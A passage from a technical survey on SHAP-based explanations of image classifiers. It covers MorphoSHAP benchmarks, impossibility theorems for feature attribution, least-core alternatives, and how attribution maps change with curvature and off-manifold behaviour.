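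MorphoSHAP, which treats shapes as the players, finds them by comparing the image with a series of brightness thresholds. It takes connected areas above or below a threshold as candidates, fills their holes, and discards any that overlap too much with shapes it has already kept. It then runs KernelSHAP with 1,024 samples. Besides a map, it can produce a list with entries such as "large elongated structure, +0.41". An auditor can count these entries across many images, which is not possible with pixels. The labels are imperfect. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that, in a test on 493 traffic signs with known shapes, the software found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of cases.

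The table below compares MorphoSHAP with other SHAP methods on five datasets: photographs (ImageNet), galaxies (Galaxy10), satellite images (EuroSAT), birds (Waterbirds) and tissue cells (TissueMNIST). Each entry gives the deletion result followed by the insertion result, averaged over three classifiers.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, superpixels | Partition explainer, grid | ShapBPT | MorphoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
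| ImageNet | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.280 / 0.847 | 0.175 / 0.792 | 0.126 / 0.876 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.083 / 0.843 | 0.074 / 0.811 | 0.116 / 0.876 |
| EuroSAT | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.384 / 0.683 | 0.330 / 0.633 | 0.116 / 0.885 |
| Waterbirds | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.280 / 0.889 | 0.292 / 0.907 | 0.257 / 0.889 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.157 / 0.445 | 0.143 / 0.552 | 0.139 / 0.452 | 0.144 / 0.820 |

MorphoSHAP has the best insertion result on four datasets, and on ImageNet it was also faster than ShapBPT, at 0.13 seconds per image against 0.29. But the methods were tested differently. The test for MorphoSHAP reveals and hides whole shapes, while each of the other methods is tested with its own units, and a single large shape can restore most of the score in one step. The results for the grid and ShapBPT are easier to compare, and they qualify the results of Rashid and colleagues, because ShapBPT beats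 the grid on deletion in four of the five datasets but loses to it on insertion in four.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found that going from 32 to 256 samples improved the deletion result from 0.264 to 0.244, and that more samples made no further difference. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the players, so this shows that the ranking was good enough for these tests, but the attribution values may still have been changing.

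MorphoSHAP's shapes can lie inside one another, so its map gives each pixel the sum of the attributions of all the shapes that contain it. Completeness therefore holds for the list of shapes but not for the pixel values on the map. The software never hides the parts of the image that belong to no shape, so any evidence the classifier uses there stays visible in every masked image, raises the baseline score and gets no attribution. Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture. The grain of one hospital's scanner, used as a shortcut, would be an example.

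## What a Shapley value proves about a classifier

Even when computed exactly, a marker's Shapley value is the marker's average effect on the classifier's score over all the orders in which the image's features can be added. Auditors usually want to know something else, such as whether the score would change if the marker were slightly fainter. Several mathematical results show that they often cannot determine this from the Shapley value.

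### Three functions with the same attribution

The simplest case has a single player. Let $x$ be the brightness of the marker, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is its brightness in the image. There is only one order of arrival, so the attribution is $f(1) - f(0)$. The table compares three possible classifiers, whose scores need not be probabilities.

| Score $f(x)$ | Attribution at $x=1$ | Score at $x=0.9$ | Score at $x=1$ | Score at $x=1.1$ | Slope at $x=1$ |
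|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | −1 |

At $x=1$, where $x$ is the marker's brightness, SHAP gives the marker an attribution of 1 whether the classifier's score is $x$, $2x - x^2$ or $3x - 2x^2$. But near $x=1$, brightening the marker raises the first score, barely changes the second and lowers the third. An auditor who took the positive attribution to mean that a brighter marker raises the score would be right only about the first.

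With one player, the attribution does at least equal the effect of removing the marker completely, since each score falls by 1. With more players, the two can differ. Suppose a radiograph scores 0.5 with nothing shown, 0.1 with the marker alone, 0.5 with the lung alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the marker changes the score by −0.4 if it comes before the lung and by 0.4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet hiding the marker in the full image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5.

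### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a theorem about every attribution method that is complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if, when a score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the attribution its own term would get alone. SHAP is linear because a feature in such a sum adds the same amount whichever other features are present. The theorem also covers Integrated Gradients, which uses the same formula as GradientSHAP but usually with one fixed baseline image. The argument should also extend to the Owen values behind the partition explainer, since they have both properties.

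The theorem treats the auditor's task as a hypothesis test. The auditor wants to know how the score behaves when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value while the rest of the image stays the same. The null hypothesis might be that the score doesn't change at all, and the alternative that it changes by some definite amount. The auditor sees only the attributions $\Phi(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability $h(\Phi(f))$. If $\mathcal F_0$ and $\mathcal F_1$ are the sets of classifiers that fit the null and the alternative, the test's specificity and sensitivity are

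$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. The $\inf$ means that both figures refer to the classifier on which the test does worst.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume first that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline has some probability of falling outside the interval of width $2\delta$. If the baseline is the training set, at least one of its images must lie outside the interval; if it is one fixed image, that image must. They also assume that, for any behaviour the auditor might ask about, the family of possible classifiers contains some that behave this way inside the interval and are piecewise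 linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this second condition, because networks built from the common operation $\max(0, z)$ can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

Under these assumptions, every test based on the attributions satisfies

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

An auditor can do equally well without looking at the map. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

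The proof constructs two classifiers that the auditor cannot tell apart. If a classifier is a sum of one-feature terms $f_j$, completeness and linearity force the attribution of feature $j$ to be $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$, where $X_j$ is the feature's value in a random baseline image. Choosing how $f_j$ behaves inside the interval fixes $f_j(x_j)$, but the average also depends on values outside the interval, where a straight line with a suitable slope can move it up or down as far as necessary. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution. In particular, one classifier can ignore small changes to the feature and another can respond to them, both with an attribution of 0. The auditor's test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1-h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$.

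The proof has limits that matter for audits. With a single fixed baseline, the interval never includes the baseline value, so the theorem does not cover the effect of replacing a marker completely with the baseline. The radiograph with an attribution of 0 shows that SHAP can also be wrong about this effect, though for a different reason. The proof also applies only to SHAP methods that fill hidden parts without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for fills that fit the visible parts, but it would need a different proof.

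The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete and does not use a baseline. For the three functions above, the gradient is 1, 0 and −1, which correctly describes their behaviour near $x=1$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test based on the gradient can have a specificity and sensitivity of 1 if the changes are small enough. But in their proof the size of the change depends on the classifier, so an auditor cannot know in advance how small the changes must be. For large changes, the gradient can be badly wrong. For example, it is 0 for $2x - x^2$ at $x=1$, although removing the marker reduces the score to 0.

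### Worst cases, average cases and single pixels

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst classifier in a very large family. Training may never produce the pairs that the proof constructs, so a test that fails on a few strange classifiers could still work on nearly all real ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues give both a theoretical and an experimental answer. For the theoretical one, they take the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ask how often the attribution at $x=1$ differs in sign from the slope. Suppose $n=2$ and the baseline has mean 0 and variance between 0.5 and 1. The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when $a$ exceeds a threshold above 2. The signs therefore disagree at least whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

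The proof of this result assumes that the baseline has mean 0, but the published statement omits this condition. Without it, the claim can fail. For example, with $n=2$ and a fixed baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The result still shows that errors can be common in a very simple family, but their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. In the image datasets, they treated each pixel as a feature and tested only a sample of 10 pixels.

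They then moved each feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score changed. One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher average score. The other was to predict whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, three simpler methods did much better on some tasks: the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

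The image result is fairly weak evidence against SHAP in particular. The gradient is provably right for small enough changes, so its failure suggests the changes were too large or their effects too small to measure reliably. When the researchers tried changes below 1% of the range, rounding sometimes left the score unchanged. They also ran SHAP with a setting that hides blocks of pixels, because the images had too many pixels for an accurate calculation. A pixel's attribution could then mostly reflect the pixels around it.

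Auditors usually ask about a marker, a chest drain or a patch of background rather than a single pixel. The theorem extends to such groups of features. For any group, there are classifiers whose attributions match on every feature in it but which respond differently when all of those features change slightly. But the experiments did not test groups, so they do not show how often SHAP fails for a whole marker in a trained classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and evaluating the classifier directly on many altered inputs.

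### When attributions do carry information

The theorem leaves open whether knowing more about the classifier would help. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine which classifiers remain possible after someone sees a prediction and its explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs. If the classifier could be any decision tree, SHAP values are uninformative, even when someone receives any finite number of explanations. They are informative if the tree's depth has a small enough limit.

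Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data, not images, and what holds for shallow trees may not hold for deep networks. Their results still suggest that an auditor could ask for evidence, alongside a SHAP map, that the classifier is simple or stable near the image. They conjecture that useful explanations for every input are possible only when the classifier is already simple.

Many maps can also justify a conclusion that one map cannot. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the common practice of ignoring a feature if the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset is small. It gives an example of a function of two features whose realistic inputs form a ring. The function clearly depends on one of the features, but that feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring because SHAP also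 evaluates the function away from the ring, and the values there can cancel the feature's effect.

Their remedy is to compute SHAP values for unrealistic inputs too. If a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of values that the features can take separately, the function does not need that feature. They prove a similar guarantee for features whose average SHAP value is small, and extend it to KernelSHAP even when KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values poorly. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP.

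Shuffling every pixel this way would produce something close to noise, with each pixel from a different picture. A small average over such images would justify ignoring a pixel, but a large one would not prove that the classifier uses the pixel in real images, since the classifier might be reacting only to the noise. The guarantee is therefore more useful for ruling out a feature than for finding a shortcut.

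### Correlated players and the additivity axiom

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) made several of these criticisms earlier, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In one of their examples, the function is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and the baseline is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the attribution at $x=1$ is 2. The score is already at its maximum there, but somebody with this slightly high value of $x$ might conclude from the attribution that an even higher one would raise the score.

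They mainly argue that both standard ways of filling in hidden features cause problems. The conditional method, which is Lundberg and Lee's original definition, uses values that fit the visible features. The interventional method ignores the visible features, so it produces unrealistic inputs.

The conditional method can give credit to a part of the image that the classifier ignores. Suppose that every radiograph with a text marker also has a black border, and no other radiograph has one. The classifier responds to the marker and the lung but not to the border. Seeing the border raises the expected score as much as seeing the marker does, because the two always appear together. In the original radiograph example, the lung had an attribution of 0.3 and the marker 0.5. If the border becomes a third player, the Shapley formula gives 0.27 to each of the three, so the marker no longer looks more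 important than the lung, although the classifier is the same.

Whether the border should get any credit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Kumar and colleagues note that indirect credit can help expose a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race in a lending model. But an auditor who wants to know whether cropping the border would change the score needs the border's attribution to be 0. Kumar and colleagues also discuss a compromise that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom and makes the result depend on what the auditor knows about causes.

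In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the interventional method. They argue that dropping a feature is an intervention in the causal sense, so the fill should not depend on what remains visible. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is conceptually right and their original definition is wrong. In the radiograph example, the border would get an attribution of 0, and adding it as a player would not change the other attributions. Their argument deals well with the border but not with unrealistic inputs. They also recommend the version of SHAP to which the impossibility theorem applies.

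Kumar and colleagues' other main criticism is of the additivity axiom, which they argue suits models that are themselves sums but leads to uninformative results for others. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features with mean 0, whose current values are 100 and 0.01. The score is 1, and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. But raising the large feature by one unit adds 0.01 to the score, while raising the small one by one unit adds 100.

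A defender of SHAP can reply that the equal split is correct for removal, since setting either feature to its average of 0 eliminates the whole score. Rejecting additivity is also not enough to avoid the Shapley value, because Young derived it from strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. A critic would have to reject at least one of those axioms as well. Still, the axioms only determine how to share out a score, and the example shows that a fair share need not predict the effect of a small change. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values may help to guide an investigation, but doubt that they directly answer specific questions, such as whether a model relies on a spurious correlation.

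### Features that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare SHAP with logic-based explanations. Each logic-based explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature should get an attribution of 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

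One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features and can serve as a simplified radiograph model. For images from scanner A, the model predicts pneumonia exactly when the lung is cloudy. For images from any other scanner, it predicts pneumonia exactly when there is a text marker. If an image from scanner A shows a clear lung and a marker, the model predicts no pneumonia. The scanner and the clear lung together guarantee this prediction, so the marker is irrelevant to it.

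When all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the average output for pneumonia is 0.5. The Shapley values are −0.25 for the scanner, −0.375 for the clear lung and 0.125 for the marker, which add up to −0.5 and bring the output down to 0. The irrelevant marker has a positive value because it would matter if the scanner were different, and the Shapley formula includes groups in which the scanner is unknown.

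Huang and Marques-Silva found cases where Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones or give relevant features a value of 0, and they regard such values as misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva also ran the SHAP software on models simple enough for exact Shapley values to be calculated, and the software's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one.

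*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) responds to the possible objection that these are toy classifiers by giving examples with more than two values per feature and more than two classes. It also shows that when as few features as possible are changed to alter the prediction, none of the changed features is irrelevant. This makes the counterexamples harder to dismiss as a quirk of yes-or-no features, but it does not show how often the problem arises in image classifiers.

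A stronger reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The marker cannot change the prediction for this image, but the classifier does use it for images from other scanners. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to know this, and the Shapley value of 0.125 hints at it, while the logical explanation does not. For a patient asking why the model found no pneumonia, the scanner and the clear lung are a better explanation. The counterexample therefore shows that a nonzero value does not prove a feature mattered to a particular label, but it is a much weaker objection to using SHAP to look for shortcuts.

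The critics have also narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, partly because the formula counts groups of features that it should exclude. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the usual value function and keeps the Shapley value itself. One way to repair the example is to assign a group the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The scanner and the clear lung then have Shapley values of 0.5 each, and the marker has 0.

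*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work on corrected scores and faster ways to compute them. For a large image classifier, a value function based on guarantees would be very demanding because it would require proof that no possible content of the hidden pixels could change the label.

### The least core

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) proposes replacing the Shapley value for some images. It defines a "contextual distractor" as a part of an image that lowers the score of the class in question when it is added to all the rest of the image, even if the predicted label stays the same. The same part may raise the score when little else is visible. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so a distractor can receive a large positive attribution.

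Their alternative is the least core, another idea from game theory. It divides the full score so that no group of players gets much less than it could earn alone. If $x(S)$ is the total given to group $S$, the least core contains the divisions that satisfy

$$x(N) = v(N), \qquad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } S,$$

with the smallest possible $\varepsilon \ge 0$.

In an invented example, a picture of a cat has three players: the head, the body and a red marker. The score for "cat" depends on which of them are visible.

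| Visible parts | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Head, body or marker alone | 2 |
| Head and marker, or body and marker | 4 |
| Head and body | 6 |
| Everything | 5 |

The marker adds 2 to an empty image, 2 to one part of the cat and −1 to the whole cat, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The least core aims to give the head and body 6 together and the marker 2, but there are only 5 points to share. The smallest possible shortfall is 1.5 for each side, which leaves 4.5 for the cat and 0.5 for the marker. The head and body can split the 4.5 in several ways, so anyone who uses the least core also needs a rule for choosing a split.

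The least core gives the marker half as much credit as the Shapley value does, but neither method shows that removing the marker from this image would raise the score from 5 to 6.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the difference between the two attributions. Let $r_j$ be the distractor's average contribution when $j$ of the $m$ other parts are visible, and suppose that it never rises as more parts appear. Then the distractor's Shapley value $\phi_D$ and its share $x(D)$ in the least core satisfy

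$$\phi_D - x(D) \ge \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}(r_j - r_m) - \varepsilon.$$

For the cat, the right-hand side is 0.5, which equals the difference. The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a strong distractor also forces $\varepsilon$ to be large. If the score with nothing visible is 0, $\varepsilon$ is at least half the difference between $r_0$ and $r_m$. When the contribution falls linearly as parts appear, this large $\varepsilon$ cancels the whole bound. For the cat, if the marker added 0.5 instead of 2 to one part of the cat, both methods would give it 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees a difference only when a distractor keeps raising the score for long enough as parts appear and starts lowering it late.

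Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the difference appears in practice by training two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog image, on 30% of the cat images and on no bird images. For each network, they then selected 100 cat images in which the marker raised the cat score when the rest of the visible image gave weak evidence and lowered it when that evidence was strong. For the ResNet-50, the patches that the marker covered sufficiently had an average attribution of 0.220 with the Shapley value and 0.041 with the least core. For the vision transformer, the figures were 0.419 and −0.221.

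A search for natural distractors also used Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which people have identified features that do not belong to the main object. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire when most of the scene was already visible lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still had a Shapley value of 3.60, compared with a least-core value of 0.85.

| Network and region | Number of regions | Shapley value | Least core | Share of regions with a higher Shapley value |
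|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 354 | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, control regions | 200 | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer, distractors | 108 | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer, control regions | 200 | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The control regions affected the score but did not switch from helpful to harmful. The least core gave them more credit than the Shapley value did, so it does not simply give every region less credit. However, the researchers chose distractors that made this switch, so the results do not show how common the problem is in ordinary images.

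The red marker influenced the classifiers, but its least-core attribution of 0.041 could make it look harmless to an auditor. Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as a complement to the Shapley value and suggest that a large difference between the two may indicate a shortcut or a distractor. Computing both takes more computation because the least core has a condition for every group of players. With 64 patches, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ conditions, so the marker experiment used a sample of 6,400. Nagarajan and colleagues cite related work in which such sampling made harmful features harder to identify.

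## Why an explanation can change while the predictions stay the same

A classifier's predictions on realistic images do not determine its attribution maps. Two nearly identical images can have the same score but very different maps, because a small change to an image can sharply change the slope of the score. Two classifiers can also give the same predictions on every realistic image but have different maps, because many explanation methods depend on the classifier's output on unrealistic images. Both effects can occur without any intent to deceive, but they also make it possible to manipulate explanations.

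### Curvature

If images had only two pixels, all the images to which a classifier gives the same score, such as 0.9, would form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With $D$ pixels, they form a surface with $D-1$ dimensions. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so it is perpendicular to this surface. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends.

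Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, derived a limit on how far it can turn. They scale the gradient to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels, and call the result $h$. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, so a tight bend has a high curvature.

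For example, suppose the score depends only on a two-pixel image's distance from some fixed point, so the contours are circles. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a quarter turn on a circle of radius 0.01 is a path of length 0.016. Moving along it can change the gradient map from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which shifts all the importance from one pixel to the other. This change has length 1.41, within the bound of 1.57. On a circle of radius 1, a path of the same length turns the gradient by less than one degree.

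The theorem applies to networks built from the function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth version of the common operation $\max(0,z)$ that matches it more closely as $\beta$ grows. The proof bounds the second derivatives of the score using $\beta$ and the sizes of the network's weights. Dividing by the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood gives a bound on the curvature, and adding up how much the gradient turns along the path gives the result. The curvature bound is proportional to $\beta$, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the network before computing a map. An ordinary network, which uses $\max(0,z)$ itself, corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. Its surfaces of equal score consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

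Even moderate curvature allows a large change if the path is long. Suppose a contour of a two-pixel classifier is shaped like the outline of a bottle, open at the top. The two sides of the neck are close together, but the only path between them along the contour goes all the way round the body. The perpendiculars on the two sides point in opposite directions. Two similar images can likewise be far apart along the surface.

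The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that large changes occur. The evidence that they do comes from experiments in which Dombrowski and colleagues altered the maps produced by several explanation methods by making barely visible changes to the image.

The theorem covers gradient maps but does not apply directly to SHAP. SHAP compares scores for images with different parts visible, and those scores can be stable where the gradient is not. For example, a one-pixel image with brightness $x$ and a baseline of 0 might have the score $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. Changing $x$ by about 0.003 can reduce the slope from 2 to 0, but it changes the SHAP value by only about 0.003. The theorem does not apply directly to GradientSHAP either, because GradientSHAP averages gradients over many blended images with different scores.

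### Behaviour off the data manifold

Realistic images satisfy many constraints. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a chest X-ray contains ribs in a certain arrangement. Realistic images therefore occupy only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations, called the data manifold. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions and the image has $D$ pixels, $d$ independent directions lead from a realistic image to other realistic images, and the remaining $D-d$ lead off the manifold. Training and test images can determine a classifier's behaviour only along the manifold.

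*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that any smooth function on the $d$-dimensional manifold of realistic images can be extended to the whole $D$-dimensional space, with any smooth choice of slopes in the $D-d$ directions that lead off the manifold. So for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier that gives every realistic image the same score but has a gradient map close to the target. If the slopes and the target are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most $d/D$, because the data fix only $d$ components of the gradient, each with a squared error of at most 1, and the rest match the target exactly.

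For example, if images with 50,176 pixels lay on a 500-dimensional manifold, the error would be at most 0.01. However, this error is averaged over the whole map, and all of it could fall on a text marker that covers 1% of the image. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a target map could hide that marker. The theorem also makes the idealised assumption that realistic images lie exactly on a smooth surface. If that assumption holds, no number of realistic test images can distinguish the two classifiers.

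The theorem covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network. It does not cover SHAP, but SHAP has a similar weakness. Replacing parts of an image with grey rectangles or pieces of other images usually takes it off the manifold, so SHAP depends directly on scores that the classifier's predictions on realistic images do not determine. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that even a model that is exactly right on the data distribution can have very different Shapley values from the true function if the two differ elsewhere.

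### Two pixels that are always equal

A small example shows how this affects SHAP. Let $a$ and $b$ be two pixels that are always equal in real images and have mean 0, and let the model's score be

$$f_c(a,b) = (1-c)\,a + c\,b.$$

In real images, $b=a$, so the score is $a$ whatever the value of $c$. Testing the model on real images therefore cannot reveal $c$.

For the image (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the score is $1-c$ with only $a$ visible, $c$ with only $b$ visible, 1 with both and 0 with neither. Pixel $a$ adds $1-c$ whether it is revealed first or second, and $b$ likewise adds $c$, so their SHAP values are $1-c$ and $c$. Filling hidden pixels with values from other images gives the same result, because the model is linear and the pixels have mean 0.

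The result changes if the fill has to match the visible pixel. When only $a=1$ is visible, the hidden pixel $b$ must also be 1, so the score is 1. The same is true when only $b$ is visible. Whichever pixel is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a SHAP value of one half.

| $c$ | Model | Score at (1, 1) | SHAP values of $a$ and $b$, baseline 0 | SHAP values of $a$ and $b$, matching fill |
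|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | $b$ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | $3b - 2a$ | 1 | −2 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With the baseline, changing $c$ can make the SHAP values any two numbers that add up to 1 without changing the predictions. With the matching fill, changing $c$ does not affect the values, but each pixel gets half the credit even when the model ignores it.

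The difference matters to an auditor if the link between the pixels breaks. Suppose a new scanner turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). The score drops from 1 to $1-c$, a loss of $c$, which equals the baseline SHAP value of $b$. The matching fill predicts a loss of one half for every model. The baseline values are more useful to auditors who look for shortcuts, because they worry about this kind of change. But those values depend on the score at (1, 0), which a developer could change without affecting any test result.

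No fill avoids this trade-off. If a method uses only the scores of realistic images, it must give the same map for $c=0$ and $c=1$. Its attributions add up to 1, so in at least one case it gives credit to a pixel that the model ignores. To avoid this, a method has to use the scores of unrealistic images, and its maps can then change while the model's predictions on all realistic images stay the same. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of fill a "catch-22".

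### The case for each kind of fill

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, favour the matching fill. One of their arguments concerns a model that uses a person's gender. If the other features determine gender exactly, someone can rewrite the model to work without gender as an input and still make the same prediction for every real person. With the usual fill, gender then has a SHAP value of 0, although the model is just as biased as before. With the matching fill, the two versions have the same SHAP values. Frye and colleagues describe these values as showing dependence on the information in a feature rather than on its place in the formula.

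They also tested both fills on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the examples, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest SHAP values to the first five features. The usual fill failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when noise was very low and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The matching fill failed far less often. The usual fill combines features from different examples, which creates new outliers and distorts the scores that SHAP uses.

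This is good evidence that unrealistic fills can give wrong explanations even without manipulation. However, the test defines the correct answer by how the data arose, which favours a method that describes the data. Frye and colleagues prove that, with the matching fill, the value of each group of visible parts approaches the probability of the label given those parts as the classifier approaches the true probabilities. They present this as an advantage because the SHAP values then show which features predict the label. It is also a drawback for an auditor, because all nearly perfect classifiers would have nearly the same map, even if they used different redundant cues.

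*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which defends the usual fill, explains why the matching fill can credit a pixel that the model ignores. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function rather than the model. Revealing $b$ also reveals $a$, so $b$ is not a null player even if the model uses only $a$.

Another option is to group the linked features. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that, with the usual fill, two models can be arbitrarily close on the data and still have very different explanations, and considers grouping predictors as a remedy. If $a$ and $b$ form one player, that player gets an attribution of 1 for every $c$ and for either fill. The explanation is stable, but it no longer shows which pixel the model uses. Superpixels group neighbouring pixels, so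 they would not join a marker and a black border that always appear together if they are at opposite ends of a radiograph.

The matching fill also has practical problems, because it has to be estimated. One way, used by Covert and colleagues, is to train a copy of the classifier on partly hidden images. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that if such a copy fits its training data perfectly, it returns, for any visible part, the average score of the training images with exactly the same part. If no two training images share a patch exactly, the copy returns an image's full score from any single patch, so all patches get equal attributions. Restricting the copy during training can prevent this, but its accuracy then depends on the restrictions.

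Yeh and colleagues argue that the matching fill can also be manipulated, because someone can change the classifier on images that are rare rather than impossible. They call a value function robust if it changes little whenever the change in the classifier's score, multiplied by the probability density of the image, is small for every image. Neither a fixed baseline nor the matching fill meets this condition, but the condition is very demanding. With every part visible, the value function normally equals the classifier's score, and on a rare image that score can change a lot while the product stays small. Any ordinary SHAP method therefore fails the condition, so this result is not a reason to prefer the baseline to the matching fill.

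Their alternative multiplies the score of each filled image by the image's probability density. The attributions then add up to a difference in density-weighted scores instead of a difference in the scores themselves. In the two-pixel example, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, so they have no weight, and the two pixels again get equal shares for every $c$. This method therefore has the same trade-off.

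### Limits on how far a SHAP map can change

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved limits for methods that hide parts of the input, including SHAP. A part's Shapley value is a weighted average of scores with the part visible, minus a weighted average of scores with it hidden. If none of these scores changes by more than some amount, neither average does, so the attribution changes by at most twice that amount. For two classifiers $f$ and $f'$ and an image with $d$ parts, this gives

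$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max|f - f'|.$$

The maximum is taken over all possible inputs when the fill is a fixed baseline or pieces of other images, but only over inputs on the data manifold when the matching fill is used. The models in the two-pixel example agree exactly on the manifold, so the matching fill must give them the same SHAP values.

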